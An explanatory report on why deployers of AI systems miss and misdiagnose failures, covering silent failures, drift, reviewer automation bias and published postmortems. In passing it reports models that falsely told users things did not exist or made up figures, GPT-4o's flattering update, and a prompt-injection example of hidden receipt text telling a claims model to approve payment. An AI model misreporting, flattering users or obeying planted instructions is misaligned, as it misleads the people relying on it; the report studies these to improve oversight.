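# Why organisations fail to detect, diagnose and respond to failures in the AI systems they deploy

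## What a deployed AI system consists of, and how incidents are normally handled

Companies, hospitals and government offices now use AI systems for everyday work such as answering customers, sorting documents and settling small insurance claims. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products is called the system's deployer. When the system fails, the deployer has to notice, find the cause and respond. All three are harder with AI than with ordinary software, partly for technical reasons and partly because a deployed system belongs to several parties, none of which sees the whole system.

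An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system's behaviour, manipulation or unavailability causes harm or nearly does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions and found that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. The wider definition is more useful to a deployer because a wrong payment that a clerk catches by luck points to the same fault as one that goes out.

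### The layers of a deployment

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant. After a power cut, a customer claims for a freezer full of spoiled food and attaches photographs and a receipt. The assistant reads the claim, finds the customer's policy, checks whether it covers the loss, looks for signs of fraud and recommends a payment. A claims handler approves it.

This insurer is invented, but real ones work in much the same way. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system for simple claims with seven AI agents and a human who makes the final payout decision. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, rather than only answering in text.) Allianz's German pet insurance is more automated. *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, also from Allianz, reports that software handled 49.7% of its claims from start to finish in 2025 and passed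 the cases it was uncertain about to staff.

The claims assistant is built around a model, the trained network that turns the text and images of a claim into a written recommendation. The insurer rents the model from a provider, the company that trains or serves it, and the model runs on the provider's servers. The harness surrounds the model and consists of settings, memory, standing instructions on how to treat claims, and the code that connects the model to everything else. It fetches documents, such as the policy wording and the claims handbook, and adds them to what the model reads. It also connects the model to tools that look up the customer's record, run the fraud check and put a payment in the queue. The system also includes the claims staff and the customers.

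| Layer | Who can see into it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, and only in part; the insurer sees what goes in and what comes out | The provider |
| Provider's servers | The provider | The provider |
| Harness | The insurer's engineers, or a software vendor if the insurer bought it ready-made | The same people |
| Retrieved documents | The departments that keep them; the engineers too, if the harness records what it fetched | Those departments, and customers where the document is an attachment |
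| Tools | The owner of each tool, inside or outside the insurer | The same owner |
| Claims staff | Their managers, if somebody measures how often staff overrule the assistant | Management |
| Customers | The customers themselves, until they complain | Nobody at the insurer |

The split varies. An insurer that downloads a model with open weights and runs it on its own machines takes over the first two rows, but it doesn't understand the model any better as a result. An insurer that buys a finished claims product from a vendor may not be able to see the harness either.

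A failure can begin in any of these layers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides agent systems along similar lines and gives examples for each part. In May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, although the model itself had not changed. In another example, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. Similarly, the insurer's assistant might be unable to reach a customer's policy and fall back on what policies usually cover. The handler would see a sensible paragraph and have no reason to think that anything had broken.

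Evidence about such a failure is also split among several parties. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers may hold records that others lack, such as the model's written reasoning, while users may be the only ones who know which permissions and account settings they gave an agent. Sidhu and colleagues conclude more generally that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

### The ordinary incident cycle

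Software and security teams had routines for handling incidents long before language models arrived. The routines differ in detail but share five steps: detect, diagnose, contain, recover and learn.

Detection usually starts with a monitor, a program that counts events and raises an alert when the count passes a set limit. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from Microsoft's cloud that raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within sixty minutes, and attaches a list of the failures. In the paper's example, an engineer could see from the list that the application's secret keys had expired. Incident handling works best in cases like this, where the alert more or less contains the diagnosis.

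Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large systems, describes diagnosis as repeatedly forming a hypothesis about the cause and testing it. Recent changes are a good place to look, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. A test case that reproduces the fault makes diagnosis faster.

Containment often comes before diagnosis, despite its place in the list. The same chapter advises engineers facing a major outage to divert traffic or switch off the broken part before looking for the cause, and to save the logs for later. Recovery then restores normal service, often through a rollback to an earlier version known to work. The team finishes with a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues add in *Incident Management Guide* that the postmortem should blame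 nobody, since blame does not help people learn.

Security teams follow a similar cycle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to draw it as a loop, from preparation through detection and containment to a review that informed the next round of preparation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the loop because incidents are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months. It recommends that teams share lessons as they learn them rather than wait until the incident is over.

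### Three assumptions, and how AI weakens them

LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn't built for AI* (2026), an article for engineering managers, identifies three assumptions behind this routine, namely that a failure shows up as an error, that somebody can reproduce it, and that the person on call has a means to fix it. Each assumption is less reliable with a language model, though the article overstates this when it argues that "all three stop being true at the same time."

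Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends watching four signals above all: how many requests arrive, how long they take, how many fail, and how full the system is. The claims assistant can refuse a valid claim while all four look healthy, because the server returns its usual success code along with the mistaken letter. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* also describes this gap in ordinary software, where a page can load correctly with the wrong content, and says that only an end-to-end test of the whole system would catch it. This is one of several kinds of failure in ordinary software, but it is the kind deployers should most expect from a system whose product is text and judgement.

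The best figures on this come from Chen and colleagues, who studied Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. The data are old by the standards of the field, and 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the gap reflects immature monitoring rather than anything peculiar to AI. Among the severe AI incidents that the researchers read closely, 14.5% involved invalid output that the service returned without any error. The other 85.5% were slow services and failed deployments, which the ordinary routine handles reasonably well, but the records omit incidents that nobody noticed.

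AI incidents are hard to reproduce because the same input can give different outputs. A claims handler who resubmits a wrongly refused claim may see the assistant approve it. Turning down the model's randomness setting does not fully solve this, LeadDev explains, because a provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic. Agents also combine tools and data as they go, so the conditions behind an incident "may never have existed during development or testing", according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents. Microsoft's engineers took about 70% longer on average to bring AI incidents under control than other incidents. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of diagnosis, because an odd output can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse,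 and engineers cannot tell which from the output alone.

The engineer on call at the insurer can edit the assistant's standing instructions and perhaps switch it off, but she cannot repair the model. The people who chose the model are often in a different team and do not answer the alerts. Dependence on outsiders is not new, and Nelson and colleagues already advise organisations to settle by contract who does what when an incident involves a cloud provider. But a cloud outage is obvious to both sides, whereas an insurer with a dozen badly reasoned refusals must first persuade the model's provider that there is a fault.

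Switching the system off may also come too late. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents, points out that an agent's side effects build up across steps and tools. By the time anyone stops the claims assistant, it may have queued payments, sent letters and marked honest customers as suspected fraudsters, and somebody has to find and undo each of these actions.

### Operational opacity

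A deployer in this position does not know enough about its system's behaviour to notice, explain and correct failures. *Operational opacity* is a working term for that condition, not an established one. It covers more than the problem of neural networks being black boxes, because much of what the insurer does not know has little to do with them.

The broadest survey of the problem so far comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For the report known as NIST AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops, along with about 200 outside experts. The authors sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring, each of which asks something different of the claims assistant:

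- Functionality: are its recommendations still right?
- Operational: does it answer, and in reasonable time?
- Human factors: can handlers and customers understand it, and is the quality good?
- Security: is anyone attacking or misusing it?
- Compliance: does it keep to insurance law and the company's own rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what does it do to people across thousands of claims?

Participants agreed that organisations need to monitor AI after deployment, but not on how to do it. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology as "nascent". One participant said it is often unclear what to monitor, and another did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found something odd. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which focused more on security. This may mean that researchers have neglected human factors,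 which practitioners worry about. The evidence is expert opinion recorded in the organisers' notes, so it identifies the difficulties well but does not measure how often failures go unnoticed.

The report's material also helps to separate four sources of operational opacity, which call for different remedies.

The model's inner workings are opaque to everyone, including the provider. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes had combined to cause it. Contracts and logging systems cannot give the insurer an answer that the provider does not have, so only research can help.

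Unlike the model itself, the system around it can be understood if people keep records. Suppose the assistant refused a claim because the harness fetched last year's policy wording. Engineers could find this error in minutes with a trace, the stored record of one run with its inputs, documents, settings, tool calls and outputs. Without one, they may well blame the model. Workshop participants complained that logs are scattered across many systems, a problem that is easy to understand but tedious to fix.

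Vendors, meaning providers and anyone else who sells a product built on a model, also withhold some of what they know from their customers. Rao and colleagues list trade secrets, fear of legal exposure and privacy promises to other customers among the reasons. A provider, in turn, may not know what its model is doing in an insurance office unless the insurer tells it. Contracts and regulation can partly address these problems.

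Finally, an organisation may not know which AI systems it runs. Staff paste claims into chatbots on their personal accounts, and suppliers add AI features to software that the company bought years ago. Keeping track takes real work at a large firm, and Allianz (2026) has more than 900 AI use cases on its internal register. Nobody can monitor a system that is missing from the register, but the deployer can fix this almost entirely on its own.

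Failures in the claims assistant have three main causes. The first is technical faults, such as a bug on the provider's servers or a bad edit to the standing instructions. The second is manipulation by attackers, such as a claimant who hides text in a receipt telling the model to approve the payment. The third is disruption or unannounced change at a vendor, which may have an outage, withdraw a model or quietly replace it with a new version. The insurer's existing alarms will usually detect an outage, but they usually won't detect that recommendations have become worse, whatever the cause.

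## Why wrong outputs raise no alarm

Suppose the claims assistant misreads the policy and refuses to pay for the spoiled food in the freezer. The provider's server replies within a few seconds and returns the code for success. The reply contains the required fields: a decision, an amount and a paragraph of reasons. A program confirms that the decision is a permitted value and that the amount is a number. The paragraph cites the customer's actual policy and reads well. The insurer still owes the customer the money, but nothing its monitors count has changed.

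Engineers call a wrong output that raises no alarm a silent failure. Because the system produces no error or alert, people learn of the failure through a complaint, through an audit or by chance.

### Loud failures and silent ones

AI failures are easier to detect when they produce an error code. For example, when an organisation sends more requests than its provider allows, the server rejects the excess with a specific code. Software can count these errors, wait and try again, or send the request to another model, and engineers can identify the cause from the code. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a report by a company that sells monitoring software, draws on records from more than a thousand of its customers. In February 2026, 5% of their calls to models returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from exceeding such limits. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and almost a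 third of those errors came from exceeding limits. The other 98% of calls in March counted as successes, including any that returned a fluent wrong answer.

Common monitoring tools count a request as successful if it returns a success code in reasonable time, according to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to models. In one of its examples, a program between the user and the model drops an important message from the conversation. The model gives a well-formed answer without having seen the message, and the tools report a 100% success rate. According to LeadDev, the model's confidence is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either.

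A failure that raises an error can also become silent as it passes through the harness. In one case from Ezell and colleagues, a request limit blocked a customer service agent's lookup, and the agent gave generic advice instead. Tools can cause the same problem without raising an error. Suppose the claims assistant searches for cover under "storm", but the policy database only uses the term "weather event". The database may return an empty list, just as it would if the customer had no cover.

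Li and Guo (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested twelve models on tools with this kind of trap. When a tool's description gave only examples of the permitted terms, the models got the term wrong in all 88 attempts. They detected the resulting silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they reported to the user that something did not exist when it did, and in 12% they made up a figure. These percentages apply to this one trap and are weak evidence about silent failures in general. The trap is common, though: of 2,501 published tool descriptions that Li and Guo examined, 40.1% stated at least one rule in prose that the machine-readable part left out. In the tests, moving the list of permitted terms into the machine-readable part eliminated the failure.

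A known check would have caught many silent failures. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes these from failures that no available signal would reveal. One preventable failure involved Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Software that compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy might have caught the error.

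Automatic checks work best against failures that somebody has already seen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of postmortems from one agent system with thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. The tests and checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, but they stopped 87% of them from happening again. A person reading the output was the most effective detector.

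It is hard to say how common silent failures are. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but this is weak evidence because the sample is small, one category in the scheme is silent by definition, and incidents that reach court documents are hardly typical. Chen and colleagues found a much lower share at Microsoft, but their figure is no more reliable because it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

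### Missing ground truth

Recognising a wrong output requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome to check it against. Ground truth often arrives late, and sometimes never arrives.

A bank that uses a model to decide on loans learns whether the borrowers it approves repay only over months or years. If the bank counts a loan as bad when the borrower falls seriously behind within the first year, it cannot fully judge January's decisions until the following January. By then, a fault that began in January may have affected a year of lending. This delay sets a minimum for the time to detect, which runs from the start of a failure until someone responsible knows of it.

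When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can eventually count its bad approvals but not its bad refusals. A model that becomes too strict may appear to improve, because the few borrowers it still accepts are the safest and rarely default.

An insurer that relies on complaints to find errors will hear about some of its wrong refusals and almost none of its overpayments. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused may complain if she knows her policy well enough to object, but a customer who is paid too much has no reason to call.

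Acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence of whether it was right. If a hospital's model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the record may look the same as it would after a false alarm.

### Kinds of drift

A system that worked well at launch can become less accurate, even if nobody changes it, through drift, a change over time in its inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Only some kinds of drift can be detected without ground truth.

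In input drift, the cases change. After a flood, the insurer might receive hundreds of water-damage claims with blurred photographs, although it tested the assistant mostly on tidy claims for broken appliances. The rules for a correct decision are the same, but more of the claims are now of a kind the assistant handles poorly. The insurer can see that the claims look different without knowing the right answer to any of them. But input drift often doesn't reduce accuracy, so the insurer cannot tell from this difference alone whether accuracy has fallen.

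The mix of right answers can also change, which statisticians call label shift. If fraud rises from 1% to 3% of claims, a fraud check that misses half of all frauds will let through three times as many, even though the check is no worse than before.

Concept drift is the hardest kind to notice, because the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose the insurer rewrites its policy to exclude the contents of freezers, but the assistant keeps using the old wording and approves claims it should now refuse. The claims look the same as last year's, so statistics about the inputs don't reveal the error. Only comparing the assistant's decisions with the new policy does.

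Bajaj also counts a provider's unannounced update to its model as drift. The symptoms are similar, but the system has changed rather than the world around it, and the deployer may need the provider's help to confirm the update.

Gradual decline is also harder to notice. If the assistant's error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, no month will look much different from the one before. The insurer will notice the increase only if it compares each month with a fixed starting point.

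### How many outputs someone has to read

Where outcomes do not arrive by themselves, people have to read a sample of outputs and judge them. Suppose that 0.8% of the assistant's recommendations are bad, and that reviewers recognise every bad one they see. A random recommendation is then fine with probability 0.992, and the chance that n of them are all fine is 0.992 multiplied by itself n times. This chance falls to 5% when

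n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.992) ≈ 373

A team that reads 373 random outputs therefore has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. The sample size needed hardly depends on how many outputs the system produces, so even a company with a million a month can easily check enough. But finding one bad output in 373 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.5%.

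It takes far more reading to find out whether a system has become worse. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 5.8%, and the insurer compares a sample from before the change with one from after it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual formula gives the number of outputs that reviewers must judge in each period:

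n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.058 × 0.942) / (0.058 − 0.05)² ≈ 12,500

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many outputs.

A small insurer with 1,000 claims a month cannot realistically do this. Even if staff checked every claim, they would need more than a year of claims from before the change and more than a year from after it. The table shows the smallest rise from a 5% error rate that a team would have an 80% chance of detecting, and how long the team would spend on checks at three minutes each.

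| Outputs judged in each period | Working time per period | Smallest rise the team would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 hours | from 5% to 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | from 5% to 8.1% |
| 5,000 | 250 hours | from 5% to 6.3% |
| 12,500 | 625 hours | from 5% to 5.8% |

A small deployer that reads 200 outputs a month can expect to notice when its error rate more than doubles, but probably not when it rises by half. Its monthly figures will also vary by a percentage point or two by chance. Deployers do not always take this into account. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

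An average can also hide a serious fault in one group of cases. LeadDev gives the example of a fault that affects 3% of requests, nearly all from one kind of customer. Suppose that 3% of the insurer's claims are in Polish, and the assistant's error rate on those rises from 5% to about 32%. The overall rate then rises only from 5% to 5.8%, and the insurer again needs 12,500 judged claims in each period to detect the rise. If it looked at the Polish claims separately, a few dozen from each period would be enough. But it has to guess which group to look at, and if it compares fifty groups under the same 5% rule, it should expect two or three false alarms each time.

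### Reviewers as detectors

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every bad output. In practice they miss many, partly because people tend to accept what an automated system proposes, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and contained an error that they missed in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

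Participants fixed the silent errors in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 tasks, but it was often the wrong kind, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code totalled a customer's charges and ignored refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the error in 35 tasks, but in five of those they did not recognise it.

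The 39% figure applies only to these errors, which the researchers planted in short exercises. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also had more reason to expect errors than office staff usually do, since two-thirds of the tasks contained one. Claims handlers who see hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may well look less closely. In one result that hints at this, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people.

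Professional training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice.

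*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured people's accuracy against a baseline on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. The model's suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The suggestions did no measurable harm when the model was wrong, but those were the questions where a person's independent judgement mattered most.

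Imperfect reviewers make the sampling problem worse. If the insurer's reviewers recognise only 40% of bad recommendations, they need to read 935 random outputs, rather than 373, for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Reviewers catch more errors when they know the subject. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Time also seems to matter. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An insurer that gives its handlers two minutes per claim should not expect them to catch many errors. Feedback may help too. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, apparently because they chose better tests rather than more tests,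 though practice may explain some of the gain.

Warnings have a mixed record. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, one group saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable three other AI models rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. The benefit presumably depends on the other models detecting the error. General warnings are easier to give but less dependable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that messages about possible errors made people follow wrong advice less often in two experiments but not in a third.

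Better displays can even mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

A deployer that relies on reviewers therefore needs to know how many errors they catch. The approval rate alone is a poor test of this. LeadDev suggests that reviewers who approve more than about 95% of outputs are merely confirming them, but if 99% of the outputs are correct, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. A better test is to slip some known wrong recommendations into the queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and stop the rest before they reach customers.

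### What hospitals check

Healthcare has some of the best data on whether deployers check their AI tools, and a well-known example of what they can miss. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model to predict sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although outsiders had published little about its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

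Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scores would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so the figures are out of date, but the case still shows how such a failure can stay hidden. The software ran normally and produced a score for every patient. A doctor who recognised sepsis without an alert had no particular reason to report that the model had missed it. The pattern became clear only when researchers compared thousands of scores with what had happened to the patients.

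Most American hospitals that use predictive AI now report doing some checking of this sort. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey from 2024. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. After adoption, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Far more hospitals did not know whether they did this (18%) than said they did not (the remaining 3% or so).

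These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. About half of those invited responded, usually through the chief information officer, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a monthly comparison with patient outcomes to a glance at a dashboard. The totals also depend on how analysts count the answers. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* covered an earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 61% of hospitals with such models had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. For the same year, Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73%. They found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check accuracy and bias locally. Those hospitals also have the fewest patients, so failures are harder to detect in their data.

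Hospitals have meanwhile adopted AI tools that are harder to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, against 69% for predictive AI. They did not measure monitoring, so the newest national figures on monitoring cover only predictive tools. The most common generative use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Staff can compare a sepsis prediction with what later happens to the patient, but they have to check a drafted note against what the doctor and patient said. Unless the hospital keeps the recording, the doctor who signs the note may be the only member of staff who can tell whether it is accurate.

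## Technical faults: what three published postmortems show

The companies that build AI models have far better access to them than any hospital or insurer does, yet they can take weeks to find a fault in their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published unusually detailed postmortems of three such cases.

### Anthropic's servers, August to September 2025

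In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found these complaints hard to tell apart from the ones it always receives, and began investigating only in late August, after they had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models on its servers, not to changes in the models themselves.

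The routing bug came first. Anthropic had set up separate servers for a planned version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

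About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This figure is much higher than 0.8% partly because programmers send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the chances were not independent. The system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as before, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

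On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers then occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. A status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) shows that Anthropic undid a server update for Opus 4.1 after just over two days. The dates match those of the corrupted output, but the corruption continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic's postmortem does not explain why it lasted longer in Sonnet 4.

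The third bug could rule out the best next word. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks at random from the most likely ones. After "The capital of France is", the server should almost always pick "Paris". With this bug, the server might lose "Paris" as an option and have to pick something worse.

Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token with the randomness setting at zero. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after correcting the mismatch, which they believed was the underlying cause. But the workaround had accidentally been hiding another bug. This one was in the compiler, the program that translates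 code into instructions for the chip, and it sometimes caused the servers' shortcut for finding the most likely tokens to return completely wrong results.

The compiler bug was also hard to reproduce, because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It undid the change in Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

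Anthropic's usual tests had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still answer a test question correctly. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones, which protected privacy but hid the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient, and developed tests that better distinguish a working server from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, and to develop better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

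### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic received another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Its postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes them to three product changes, mostly in the harness around the model. Customers who called the models directly from their own software were unaffected.

One change was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons. The default for Opus 4.6 was high, but for some users the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed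 the change.

The next problem was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. The program normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic's servers hold recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store that makes them cheaper to process again, but clear them after a period without activity. On 26 March Anthropic released a change intended to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away. The change was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

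Instead, the program deleted the model's older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. As a result, the model had no record of why it was doing things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing the cached conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

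The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to the display of reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

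Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, are normal for some customers. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in them than in recently started ones. A test suite of short, uninterrupted tasks would miss much of how he works.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the standing instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the word limits in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.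 Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The company does not name the evaluation or give its size, so it is hard to know how much the instruction harmed users.

Anthropic gave users a less complete explanation before it found the caching bug. In early April Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to complaints on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny). He pointed to the lower effort setting and to a February change that let the model decide how long to reason. When a user objected that the model rushed even at high effort, he asked for a bug report to see whether there was a real issue or the behaviour was "within variance".

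Another user sent the identifiers of five sessions. Cherny read the sessions and found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, although effort was set to high. He suggested turning off the February feature, but the user reported that this did not help. The postmortem does not list the feature as a cause.

One customer's records also suggest that the trouble began almost three weeks before the first change named in Anthropic's postmortem. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 Claude Code sessions. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the analysis is apparently the work of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Until 12 February, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit. The ratio then fell to 2.8, and by mid-March it was 2.0.

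This is not strong evidence of a fourth fault. The figures imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period, compared with about 14,000 in the next three weeks, and they come from one customer whose projects were changing. Claude also wrote the analysis. But reads per edit are easy to track, and this customer's ratio fell well before Anthropic acknowledged a problem.

Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after it lowered the effort setting. By then many customers had stopped believing the company. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements had implied that nothing was wrong, though Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency. A technology executive quoted in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that customers need a notice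 during an incident, even if nobody knows the cause yet.

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to the standing instructions, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. It found that its newer model, Opus 4.7, could find the caching bug in a code review when given all the relevant code, whereas Opus 4.6 could not, so it is giving its review tool access to more code.

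### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

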